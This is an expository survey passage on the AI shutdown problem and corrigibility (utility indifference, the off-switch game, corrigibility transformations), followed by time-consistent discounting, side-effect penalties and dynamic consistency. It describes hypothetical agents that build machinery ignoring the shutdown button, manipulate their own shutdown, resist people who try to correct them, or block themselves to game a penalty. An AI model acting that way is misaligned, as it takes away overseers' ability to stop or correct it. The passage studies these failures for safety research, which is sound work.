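An agent that is indifferent to the button doesn't mind if the button stops working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction site. With a little extra effort, it could make the machinery halt when someone presses the button. Suppose this effort lowers the value of its task from 10 to 9.99, while without it a shutdown would be worth -1,000 under U_S. If the agent skips the effort, f rises to 1,010 and cancels the loss. The agent still expects 10, which is more than 9.99, so it builds machinery that ignores the button, however large the loss.

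On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the ignoring agent has a similar weakness. It won't take a detour to keep the user within reach, though it also won't take one to avoid the user.

In a stranger failure, an agent watches a coin toss that is worth 10 to it if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the expected value is 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which raises E[U_N | no press] to 10. The agent builds the arm because it then receives 10 even after tails, although the coin is no more likely to land heads than before.

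Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which critics accuse of recommending actions that bring good news without causing anything good. The agent could take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes. If it couldn't reach its own button, it might commit itself to doing damage whenever an outcome was worse than it expected, so that the programmers would press the button. Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the machinery, but the agent still takes bad bets, as if it had false beliefs.

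The timing of the compensating reward matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which studies assistance games, tests a cruder scheme. When the agent is shut down, it receives the reward it would have expected to get after reaching a state where shutdown is possible. The agent may still prefer a route that never reaches such a state. In one example, it stays on the route where shutdown is possible only because avoiding that route carries a slight penalty.

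Compensating an agent with reward also doesn't give its user the ability to shut it down. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an indifferent agent will follow shutdown instructions and benefit its user, but only when the user stays vigilant and remains able to shut down the agent and all its subagents, and when being cautious doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The construction site violates the condition about subagents.

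### Would doubt be enough?

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction without any payment, because the person correcting it may know better. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) credits this point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and contrasts such an agent with one that treats every intervention as another obstacle to overcome. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) works out how much the doubt is worth. If the agent's beliefs about the value of an action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from letting a person decide is:

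σ² × (average responsiveness of the person's decision to the action's value) − (expected loss if the person's decision were random)

The loss grows with the size of μ. If the agent has no doubt, σ² = 0 and only the loss remains. Even a very uncertain agent can have no reason to defer if the person's decisions don't track the action's value.

Soares and colleagues object that doubt of this kind doesn't cover mistakes in how the agent resolves it. They describe an agent that must maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. The programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. Instead, it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. It never doubted that satisfaction was the right thing to measure. A wrong likelihood causes the same fault in direct learning, and more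 evidence doesn't remove it.

Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns its reward through an uninfluenceable process and plans for what it might learn. The agent would ignore the possibility that someone might change the learning process itself, so it would have no reason to stop the user from replacing that process with a fixed reward function if the learning went wrong.

### Newer designs and an impossibility result

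*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) replaces the compensating reward in utility indifference with a forecast. At each step, the agent predicts the total reward it would get if it refused to shut down. It receives this forecast as its reward whether or not it accepts shutdown, plus a bonus if it accepts. In the paper's gridworld, reaching the goal gives a reward of 32 and the bonus is 8. If the agent expects to reach the goal after ten steps, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the forecast is about 19.2, so it gets 19.2 for refusing and 27.2 for accepting. It still has a reason to work towards the goal, because progress raises the forecast. It also counts only the current step's reward, so it has no reason to cause later shutdown signals to collect their bonuses.

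The forecast should also remove the motive for building the arm. It depends on what the agent would earn by refusing, including after tails, so the average is 5 with or without the arm. Soares and colleagues had suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this failure. The paper's experiments trained small neural networks. In one test, agents trained in the other ways accepted shutdown less than 10% of the time and went on to the goal instead. Results from a small grid are weak evidence about a more capable agent, whose forecasts of what it would earn by refusing may be much less accurate.

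*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no simpler design based on a single reward function, added up over time with discounting, can meet all five of the conditions from 2015 in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can't see the full state, but it can always switch itself off, for zero reward from then on, or tamper with its reward, which then stays at a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. An agent that maximises observed reward, like the one that set both numbers to +1, has a reason to tamper. An agent that judged the tampering by its current function would see no benefit in the higher number, but it would still have a motive to avoid the zero reward for switching off.

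A designer can rank obedience strictly above every other consideration instead of adding them all into a single sum. The other considerations then only decide between equally obedient options. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses a proposal of this kind by Benavoli and notes that it works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the switch to a safe state. Soares and colleagues worried that an agent that preserves its ability to shut down above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it still can.

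*The Law of Stop* also describes a proposal by Conitzer to make being switched off the agent's main goal. A weak agent can't get itself switched off, so it does its assigned work as a secondary goal, while an agent strong enough to escape its containment would shut itself down. The proposal deliberately breaks the rule against causing a shutdown. An agent that wants to be switched off but can't do it alone may cause harm until somebody does it, which is the same danger that Soares and colleagues saw in setting c too high.

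*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent avoid causing shutdown requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe ought to encourage one. It also makes the remaining requirements depend on specified circumstances, because the right response to a request may vary with them. An agent could then ask to be stopped before it did serious harm. But designers would still need some rule against the arm that shuts the agent down because of a lost coin toss.

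All these designs start from a utility function or reward that someone writes down, whereas a trained system may acquire its attitude to correction from training. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that corrigibility is a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a roughly corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a mechanism for this, in which training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown. But the paper conjectures the opposite, that trained systems will by default treat their goals as settled and so treat human intervention as a hindrance. It acknowledges that no result yet decides between the two views.

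## Goals measured from the present moment

An agent can disagree with its later self even if its reward function can't be changed and the agent knows that function for certain. Many agents evaluate the future from the present moment, by giving less weight to distant rewards or by looking only a few steps ahead. The weight they give to a particular future reward therefore changes as time passes, and a plan that once scored best may no longer do so.

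### Discounting by delay

An agent discounts a future reward by multiplying it by a weight, which is usually smaller the longer the agent has to wait. Strotz distinguished two reasons someone might give a particular weight to drinking champagne next September 26. One is that the date is a certain length of time away, and the other is that it is their birthday. As the date approaches, a weight based on the delay usually rises, while one based on the birthday stays the same.

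Suppose the weight on a reward d years away depends only on d, and call it λ(d). In 1956, someone dividing their spending between 1957 and 1958 compares λ(1) with λ(2). In 1957, the same decision depends on λ(0) and λ(1). The two decisions are sure to agree only if λ(2)/λ(1) = λ(1)/λ(0). Applying the same argument to every later pair of years gives a constant ratio k, so λ(d) = k^d. This is exponential discounting, also called geometric discounting, and Strotz named it the harmony case. Under any other rule based on delay alone, a person will in some situations drop their plan without having learned anything new.

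People often seem to break this rule. Lattimore and Hutter recount that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d days away the weight 1/(1 + kd), can produce both preferences. Under this weighting, the $110 is always worth more when both payments are a month away, but an immediate $100 is worth more than $110 tomorrow if k is above 0.1.

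*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with three steps. An agent can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home. If it buys the membership, it can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home. If it exercises, the benefits bring a reward of 30 at the next step. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The weight on a reward d steps away is 1/(1 + d), so the first three weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

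| Plan | Score at the start | Score after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
| Buy, go home | −1 | 0 |
| Go home at once | 0 | (no longer possible) |

The agent buys the membership to exercise, but then goes home instead. Exercise is worthwhile only if the weight on the benefits is more than 16/30, or about 0.53, of the weight on the exertion. This ratio is 1/3 ÷ 1/2, or about 0.67, at the start, and 1/2 ÷ 1, or 0.5, after the purchase. It drops because hyperbolic weights fall most steeply over the first few steps, so the exertion counts for more relative to the benefits once it is next.

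Under its first evaluation, a naive agent gets −1, a sophisticated one goes straight home and gets 0, and a committed one exercises and gets 1. The sophisticated agent would therefore give up almost 1 to bind its later self. It could also use the kind of penalty Strotz described, arranging to lose 2 whenever it left the gym without exercising. Its later self would then prefer −1 to −2 and exercise, so the agent would never incur the penalty.

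An agent that discounts exponentially never gets into this position. If it multiplies the weight of a reward by γ for each step of delay, it buys the membership only when γ is above about 0.59, but once it has one, it exercises whenever γ is above 0.53. If γ is between these values, it would use a membership that someone gave it but would not buy one, and its present and future selves agree on this.

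Skalse and Abate study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Suppose an observer watches someone buy a membership and go home. If the observer assumes that the person discounts exponentially and that going home is worth nothing, whether before or after the purchase, they have to conclude that the person finds buying a membership neutral or pleasant in itself. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, its behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its reward function to determine which policy is best for it, even if the observer knows how it discounts. An assistant that learns what its user wants by watching them therefore needs other evidence too, at least if the user discounts hyperbolically.

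### Which weights keep plans stable

Strotz's result covers weights that depend only on delay. An agent's weights could also change with its age, as when a person starts thinking about retirement only in adulthood. In *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), an expanded version of their 2011 paper, Lattimore and Hutter determine exactly which of these agents are consistent.

Write w_k(t) for the weight that the agent gives, at step k, to reward arriving at step t. The agent keeps to its plans in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

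w_k(t) = α_k × w_1(t) for every t from k onwards.

Each later set of weights must be the first set, from that step on, multiplied by a positive constant. This condition is sufficient because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the policies, so the later self ranks the remaining plans as the first self did.

For the other direction, suppose the later weights are not a rescaling of the first. Then two steps have weights with one ratio at the start and a different ratio at step k. Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which the agent must choose between a reward of 1 at the later of these steps and a reward of r at the earlier one, with r halfway between the two ratios. The agent's selves at the start and at step k then make opposite choices. In the gym example, the ratios are 2/3 and 1/2, so r is 7/12. At the start, the agent prefers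 to wait for the 1, because it is worth 1/3 and the 7/12 is worth only 7/24. One step later, the agent prefers to take the 7/12, because the 1 is now worth only 1/2.

The theorem includes Strotz's result as a special case. If the weights depend only on delay, moving forward one step shifts the whole list. The shifted list is a multiple of the original only if each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before.

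It also allows many rules that Strotz's assumption excludes. Suppose the gym agent attaches the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to steps 1, 2 and 3, rather than to delays of 0, 1 and 2. At the start it scores every plan as before. After buying the membership, it scores exercising at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so it exercises. The weights are the same as in the hyperbolic case, but the agent doesn't restart the count from its new present.

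Some economists have overlooked this possibility. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems* (2017), Strulik complains that later writers sometimes forgot the "if" in Strotz's theorem and came to believe that any discounting other than exponential leads to inconsistency. He proposes the following weight for a planner who decides at time t₀ about a benefit at time t:

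((1 + αt₀) / (1 + αt))^β

Here α is positive and β is above 1, which keeps the total finite over an endless future. The weight is 1 when t = t₀ and then falls hyperbolically, but the decision time appears only in the numerator, which multiplies every future benefit equally. The weight therefore meets the condition in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

Strulik applies this to a fishery or forest that regrows at a limited rate. Under exponential discounting, if the discount rate is higher than the resource's fastest natural growth rate, the best plan is to run the stock down towards zero. Under his rule, the discount rate shrinks towards zero over time, so it eventually drops below the growth rate, and harvesting settles at the largest yield the resource can sustain. However, the planners' successors have to keep counting time from the original date. If each restarted the count on taking office,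 the rule would become ordinary hyperbolic discounting, and they would revise their predecessors' plans.

A discount rate that falls with age may also help an agent learn. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent with exponential discounting has no reason to explore beyond a certain amount, because the benefits of learning more come too late to matter much. If the weight on step t is t^(−β), with β above 1, the agent looks ahead a distance roughly proportional to its age and remains time-consistent.

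A small departure from the rule need not do great damage. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent's loss from changing its plans, as its first self measures it, is at most the sum of the differences between each self's weights and the next self's, plus a small allowance for rewards in the distant future. Rounding errors in a computer's discount factors are therefore harmless. But the bound can't be lowered much, because in some environments the loss comes very close to it.

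### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The birthday champagne and the gym both involve someone whose preferences depend on time, but only the gym leads to a disagreement. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines three properties that help to separate the cases:

- Preferences are stationary if delaying two payments by the same amount never changes which one the person prefers today.
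- They are time-invariant if the person always makes the same choice between the same payments at the same delays, whatever the date.
- They are time-consistent if the person ranks two payments on fixed dates the same way whenever they consider them.

Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, suppose someone with stationary and time-invariant preferences would rather have $110 in six days than $100 in five. Time invariance means that tomorrow they will still prefer $110 in six days to $100 in five. Stationarity means that they will then also prefer $110 in five days to $100 in four, which are the original payment dates. So tomorrow's ranking of those dated payments matches today's.

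A person's preferences can therefore have all three properties, just one of them, or none. The gym can illustrate the four combinations in which at least one holds:

| Weights | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent | After buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 per step of delay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exercises |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 by delay | No | Yes | No | Goes home |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 by step number | No | No | Yes | Exercises |
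| 0.9 per step of delay at the start, 0.5 after buying | Yes | No | No | Goes home |

The agent in the last row becomes more impatient. It discounts exponentially at every moment, so it gives no special weight to immediate reward. At the start it scores the plan to exercise at 8.9, but after buying the membership it scores exercise at −1.

Researchers have often inferred inconsistency from a single session. If someone prefers $100 today to $105 next week, but $105 in five weeks to $100 in four, their preferences are not stationary. That doesn't establish whether they will disagree with their later self, which researchers can learn only by asking about the same dates again later. Halevy did this with first-year economics students, who chose between a sum and a slightly different sum a week later. They chose first between payment immediately and in one week, then between payment in four weeks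 and in five. Four weeks later, they chose again between those same later dates. A second experiment used a gap of five weeks.

More than half of the students were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those had made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, like the agent in the last row. These results count against the common view that a bias towards the present is the main cause of changed plans. Halevy suggests that some students may have been short of cash at only one of the sessions, or may have doubted that a future payment would arrive, but he finds that this doesn't fully explain the difference between stationarity and consistency.

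Time consistency is also easier to defend as a requirement of rationality than stationarity is. The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the example of someone who has a preference about having wine specifically on day 10. This preference violates stationarity, but the person never disagrees with their future self about whether to have wine that day.

The distinction is useful for groups too. Suppose two people make a decision together, and one weights reward by 0.9 per step of delay and the other by 0.5. Their average weights at delays of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.7 and 0.53. If they recompute the average at every step, the weight of the third step relative to the second drops from 0.76 to 0.70 when the second step arrives, so they may abandon their joint plan even though neither person's own weights have changed. They can avoid this by keeping the weights they first agreed on. As Millner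 (2018) argues, a group can choose consistently if it doesn't also insist on time invariance.

### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A program that plans ahead can usually consider only a limited number of steps. If it always looks N steps ahead, counting the current one, it gives each of those steps a weight of 1 and everything later a weight of 0. Skalse and Abate call this bounded planning and treat it as another way of discounting by delay. Because this discounting is not exponential, it can lead to inconsistency.

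Lattimore and Hutter show how bad the result can be. At each step, an agent can take a reward and finish, or wait and receive nothing for that step. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. Suppose the agent looks two steps ahead. At the first step it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. At the second step it prefers 3/4 at the next step to 2/3 now, so it waits again. It always intends to take the reward at the next step, so it never gets anything.

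At the first step, the agent counts steps 1 and 2. Its next self will count steps 2 and 3, and will be inclined to wait because it counts step 3. The first self would prefer a successor that looked only one step ahead, since that successor would count only step 2 and take the 2/3. More generally, an agent that looks N steps ahead wants its next self to look N − 1 steps ahead, the one after that to look N − 2, and so on, so that every self counts the same final step. If the first self expects its successor to keep waiting, the best it can do alone is take 1/2 immediately. It would therefore give up as much as 1/6 to make its successor look only one step ahead.

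The first self gives no weight to step 3, so a successor that cares about step 3 is pursuing a goal the first self doesn't share. This is why the agent tries to make itself more short-sighted, which looks odd from outside.

The earlier self can also be the one that puts things off. Suppose the gym agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and no weight to later steps. At the start, it counts the exertion but not the benefits, so it scores the plan to exercise at −17 and goes home. If someone enrolled it for free, it would later value exercising at −16 + 30 = 14, so it would exercise. Its first self would give up almost 16 in reward to prevent that.

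A fixed end date removes the problem. If the agent knows it will stop after step 20, and every self counts all the steps up to then, it waits until step 20 and takes 20/21. The window then shrinks by one step each time, which is what the agent with the two-step view wanted for its successor. The learning agents in the earlier cases also had a fixed last step, so their disagreements had other causes. But a fixed end date requires the designer to know the agent's lifetime in advance, and Lattimore and Hutter add that it makes questions about long-run behaviour meaningless.

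Exponential discounting also solves this problem. With a weight of 0.9 per step, the best plan at the start is to wait until the third step and take 3/4, and that plan remains best at each step until then.

A program can discount exponentially and still look only N steps ahead to save computation. It is inconsistent in principle, but the loss shrinks quickly as N grows because the steps it ignores have little weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, Lattimore and Hutter's bound on the loss is about 2 out of a possible 5.9 when N is 10, and about 0.05 out of a possible 9 when N is 50.

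Many programs for games such as chess search to a fixed depth. Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because most strategic games don't keep offering a slightly better prize for waiting. The theorem guarantees inconsistency only in some environment, and a particular program may never encounter that environment.

### A penalty for side effects

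Some designers want a robot to achieve its goal without changing much else. One approach, attainable utility preservation, penalises the robot when an action changes how well it could achieve some other goal, compared with doing nothing at that step. Each comparison starts from the robot's current state, so the standard changes as the robot acts.

In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong works out the details of the opening section's example, in which a robot heads for a blue button while a penalty tracks its ability to reach a red one. The robot earns r the first time it stands on the blue button, with a discount factor γ per step. If it tried, it could earn p the first time it stood on the red button, so its ability to do so from n steps away is worth pγ^n. Moving from n steps to m steps from the red button therefore carries a penalty of p × |γ^n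 − γ^m|, while doing nothing carries no penalty.

The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one. A roundabout route takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from the red button. The robot can also block its own southward movement for more than 30 turns, without using up a turn. The red button lies to the south, so the robot could then reach it only by waiting nearby until the block ended and taking three steps south. The block reduces its ability to reach the red button almost to zero. The robot receives one penalty for that loss and can then walk directly to the blue button without further penalties.

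With r = 10, p = 1, γ = 0.8 and a block of 31 turns, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 1.68 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Roundabout route | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Block south, then direct route | 1.68 | 0.21 | 1.47 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot would accept a further deduction of up to 0.40 for the chance to block itself. The designer introduced the penalty to discourage the robot from passing close to the red button, but it no longer does so while the block lasts.

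According to the essay, the same incentive arises when the comparison is always with the starting state, so it doesn't depend on a moving standard as it does with hyperbolic discounting. The penalty at n steps from the red button is then p × |γ^7 − γ^n|, and the robot gains if it can ensure that reaching the red button would always take at least seven turns.

Armstrong later traced the problem to a different feature. The penalty depends on what the robot could achieve if it tried its best, and therefore on which actions are available to it. If the penalty depended only on the robot's current and previous states, it would be an ordinary reward function, even if the comparison restarted at every step. For example, blocking a move would not reduce a penalty based on the number of squares between the robot and the red button.

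He then qualified this conclusion, because it depends on how one describes the block. One can say that the block removes "south" from the robot's list of actions, or that it puts the robot in a new state where choosing "south" has the same effect as doing nothing. In the second description, the list of actions never changes, so the penalty depends only on states and the robot counts as consistent, even though it still blocks itself for the same gain.

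The second description fits the definition by rankings better, because the robot blocks a move that its later self would never have made. Calling the robot consistent still doesn't help its designer. The designer could calculate the penalty as if every action worked, so that blocking a move wouldn't change it. But the robot might then get the same result by locking a door between itself and the red button. If the penalty also ignored locked doors, it would miss real changes in what the robot can do, which the designer set out to measure.

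## The condition that separates consistent from inconsistent value functions

Most of the agents described so far can be put in the same form. At each history, the agent averages some utility function over the complete histories that might follow. Whether it agrees with its later selves depends mainly on how that utility function changes over time.

Write U_n for the utility function the agent uses after n steps, which can depend on anything that happened in those steps. The agent then scores a policy as follows:

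score(h_n, π) = sum over h_m of P(h_m | h_n, π) × U_n(h_m)

Take an earlier history h_k and a later history h_n that the agent has some chance of reaching from it. The two selves rank the continuations alike if two conditions hold:

- The later self has the earlier self's probabilities, updated by Bayes' rule on what has happened since.
- There are numbers a and b, with a above zero, such that U_n(h_m) = a × U_k(h_m) + b for every complete history h_m that continues h_n.

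The numbers a and b can change from one h_n to another, but they must be the same for all continuations of the same h_n.

### Why the two selves agree

Suppose two policies, π and π′, differ only at h_n and at the histories that continue it. Let p be the probability that the agent gets from h_k to h_n. Both policies give the same p, because they choose the same actions up to that point. The earlier self's score for π splits into two parts:

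E[U_k | h_k, π] = p × E[U_k | h_n, π] + (1 − p) × E[U_k | h_n not reached, π]

The second part is the same for π′, because the policies differ only at h_n and after it. The earlier self's scores for the two policies therefore differ by

p × (E[U_k | h_n, π] − E[U_k | h_n, π′])

By Bayes' rule, the later self uses the same probabilities as the earlier self for what follows h_n. The b cancels out, so the later self's scores differ by a times the same bracket. Since p and a are both positive, the two differences have the same sign, and the selves agree.

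The constant b allows some agents to drop past rewards and stay consistent. Suppose an agent multiplies the weight of a reward by γ for each step of delay. After n steps, it drops the rewards it has already received and divides the weights on the rest by γ^n. Then a is 1/γ^n, and b accounts for the dropped rewards, which are the same whatever the agent does next. V_f also drops past rewards, but their value depends on what the agent will believe at the end, so a constant can't account for them.

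### Why nothing weaker will do

The condition on utilities is also necessary if the agent might face a choice at h_n between any two gambles over the continuations. Let x be the continuation that the earlier self ranks highest and z the one it ranks lowest, and suppose it strictly prefers x. For any other continuation y, there is a probability q such that

U_k(y) = q × U_k(x) + (1 − q) × U_k(z)

The earlier self is then indifferent between y for certain and a gamble that gives x with probability q and z otherwise. If the later self ranks all gambles the same way, it must be indifferent too, so

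U_n(y) = q × U_n(x) + (1 − q) × U_n(z)

This holds for every y, so U_n is a straight-line function of U_k, with slope

a = (U_n(x) − U_n(z)) / (U_k(x) − U_k(z))

The slope is positive because the later self also prefers x to z. If the earlier self is indifferent between all the continuations, the later self must be too, and the condition holds with a = 1.

### The drone's utilities

The sandwich drone provides a numerical check. A delivery to the home is worth 1 if the owner is there, a delivery to the office is worth 0.6 if the owner is there, and the odds are even until the owner texts. Under V_a, the drone scores its two flights as follows:

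| When the drone evaluates the flights | Fly home | Fly to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Before the text | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After the text "office" | 0 | 0.6 |
| After the text "home" | 1 | 0 |

A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so with two destinations only the sign of the slope matters. For the text "office", the equations 0 = 0.5a + b and 0.6 = 0.3a + b give a = −3 and b = 1.5. The slope is negative, so the drone's earlier and later selves want opposite flights. For the text "home", a = 5 and b = −1.5. The slope is positive, so the two selves agree.

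That agreement depends on the drone having few options. Suppose a storm forces the drone to turn back on half its flights home. An undelivered sandwich is worth 0 under both utility functions. Before the text, the flight home scores 0.25 and the flight to the office scores 0.3. After the text "home", they score 0.5 and 0, so the drone's two selves now disagree even when the owner is at home. Non-delivery doesn't lie on the line through the other two outcomes, but this didn't affect the drone's choices until the storm made non-delivery possible.

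Dewey's rule uses the drone's final beliefs instead. If the text reads "office", flying home scores 0 and flying to the office scores 0.6, whether the drone calculates these scores before or after the text arrives. So a = 1 and b = 0, and no storm can produce a disagreement.

Someone who observes only a few choices can also see a disagreement where none exists. The economists Strack and Taubinsky conclude that the reversals commonly observed in people don't rule out time consistency, and that seemingly harmless assumptions can determine what researchers find about time preferences.

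### The six cases compared

In the table, ρ_n(R) is the probability the agent assigns to reward function R after n steps, and r_i is the reward at step i for an agent whose reward function is fixed. For the four learning agents, we sum the entries over all candidate reward functions.

| Value function | Utility after n steps | Consistent? | Term that breaks the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-history, V | ρ_m(R) × (R(h_1) + … + R(h_m)) | Yes | None |
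| Future-regarding, V_f | ρ_m(R) × (R(h_{n+1}) + … + R(h_m)) | No | The omitted ρ_m(R) × (R(h_1) + … + R(h_n)), which depends on the final belief |
| Change-averse, V_a | ρ_n(R) × (R(h_1) + … + R(h_m)) | No | ρ_n(R), which changes when the agent learns |
| Volatile, V_v | ρ_1(R) × R(h_1) + … + ρ_m(R) × R(h_m) | Yes | None |
| Non-exponential discounting by delay | λ(0) × r_{n+1} + λ(1) × r_{n+2} + … | No | λ(d+1)/λ(d), which depends on the delay d |
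| Sliding horizon of N steps | r_{n+1} + … + r_{n+N} | No | r_{n+N}, which the previous self didn't count |

V and V_v pass because n doesn't appear in their utilities, although both can still lead to terrible plans.

An agent whose user can overwrite its reward function can violate the consistency condition as badly as possible. On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the user's correction changes the sign of both stored numbers. If the agent judges the future by the currently stored function, then a = −1 after the correction, and the agent ranks every pair of continuations in the opposite order from before.

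### How V_f can still hold in expectation

V_f fails the condition on utilities even when nobody can manipulate the learning process, although it was consistent when the owner replaced the levers. Suppose the robot has cooked the pizzas and returned to the centre square. V_f leaves out the past reward, which is 0.9 if the owner later says "cook" and −0.1 if the owner says "wash", so no single constant b works for both cases.

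But the robot ranks policies by their average scores. The owner is equally likely to give either answer, so the omitted reward averages 0.4 if the robot asks. If the robot never asks, it still considers both answers equally likely, and the omitted reward is again 0.4. V and V_f therefore differ by 0.4 for every policy, so they rank the policies in the same order.

This doesn't contradict the proof of necessity, which assumes that the agent can choose any gamble over the continuations. The robot can't choose a gamble in which the owner is sure to say "cook". With a lever, it can choose that gamble, so the disagreement returns.

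Letting the robot's beliefs depend on its policy does not repair V_f. *Reward function learning* considers a robot that should already be certain of the cooking reward if its policy leads to the Cook lever. Under any one policy, this robot never expects its belief to change, as Bayes' rule requires. But the omitted reward is still 0.9 for the policy that leads to the Cook lever and −0.1 for the one that leads to the Wash lever, so V_f still ranks the two policies differently from V. *Reward function learning* therefore requires an unriggable process to satisfy Bayes' rule and also be independent of the policy.

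### Agents that do not maximise an average

The proof that an agent's present and future selves agree splits a plan's score into a part for h_n and a part for everything else. Expected utility can be split this way because it is a probability-weighted average. An agent that accounts for risk in some other way can disagree with its future self even if it always scores plans the same way.

Suppose an agent scores a plan by its average reward minus half the variance, to discourage gambling. If a fair coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent can choose a reward of 4 or 3.

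| Plan after tails | Average reward | Variance | Score before the toss | Score after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Take 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.375 | 3 |

Before the toss, the agent wants its later self to take the smaller reward after tails, because that would reduce the gap between heads and tails. Once the coin lands tails, there is no risk left, so the later self takes the larger reward of 4. The earlier self would give up almost 0.375 to prevent this.

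In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) trace the inconsistency of such preferences to the variance, which is not linear in the probabilities. They find the same problem in cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people distort probabilities. A gambler who distorts probabilities may enter a casino planning to continue after gains and stop after losses, then do the opposite.

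### Hammond's theorem and Machina's reply

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that consistent behaviour across decision trees leads to expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers x to y, and a coin toss comes before the choice. Heads gives z, and tails lets the agent choose between x and y. If the agent ignores what heads would have given once the coin lands tails, it chooses x. For its earlier self to agree, that self must prefer an even chance of x or z to an even chance of y or z, whatever z is. Requiring this for all probabilities gives the independence axiom, the main assumption behind expected utility. The agent that penalises variance violates this axiom when x = 4, y = 3 and z = 0.

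Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret over mistakes that the agent could have recognised beforehand, not regret over bad luck. In his example, from the statistician Leonard Savage, a man adds a $93.85 radio to a $2,134.56 car because the extra cost seems trivial, although he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

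Hammond considers preferences that an agent can follow in every finite decision tree without predictable regret. He proves that such preferences must rank all options without cycles and satisfy independence. They must also satisfy a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share in some event can't affect the choice between them. If the preferences are also continuous and meet some further assumptions about how they relate across states of the world, the agent maximises expected utility.

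The theorem covers only branches with positive probability, just as the proof above needs p to be above zero. A choice on a branch the agent has no chance of reaching can't change the earlier self's score, however bad the choice is. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond acknowledges that his earlier work couldn't treat these branches satisfactorily, and extends it by allowing infinitely small probabilities.

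The most disputed step is ignoring heads once the coin has landed tails. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects this step and argues that the later self should still take into account the risks it has already borne. In the coin example, the agent would still score its plan as an even chance of nothing after tails, and would take the 3 as planned. It is then consistent, but it chooses the 3 after the toss even though it would choose the 4 if offered the same two rewards without a toss.

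An example about fairness makes this easier to accept. A parent with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Once the toss has picked a winner, the parent has no reason to toss again, even though the treat could still go to either child. The loser's earlier chance of winning still matters because it made the process fair. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson extend the debate about inconsistency from preferences about risk to preferences about fairness.

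One can keep Hammond's assumption by describing the parent's result as "a treat won in a fair toss" instead of just "a treat". But if any feature of the past can count as part of a consequence, the assumption no longer rules anything out. The parent has a reason to include the toss, but it is harder to see why an agent that dislikes variance should take 3 instead of 4 because of a coin that has already landed, unless its designer wants a small spread for its own sake. If the designer does want that, giving up reward for a smaller spread doesn't show that the agent is irrational, as *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues about attitudes to risk in general.

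Weaker consistency requirements allow a wider range of preferences. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) proposes three conditions on behaviour in decision trees. For an agent with continuous preferences that favour higher chances of better outcomes, each condition is equivalent to betweenness, which means that a mixture of two gambles is never better than both or worse than both. Expected utility satisfies betweenness, but so do some theories that violate independence.

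A designer who insists on consistency may have to give up another property. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) shows that standard models can't in general combine consistency with two other properties. The first lets the designer set an agent's impatience separately from its caution about risk, and the second lets the agent be indifferent to whether it learns the result of a gamble early or late.

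### Agents that update their beliefs wrongly

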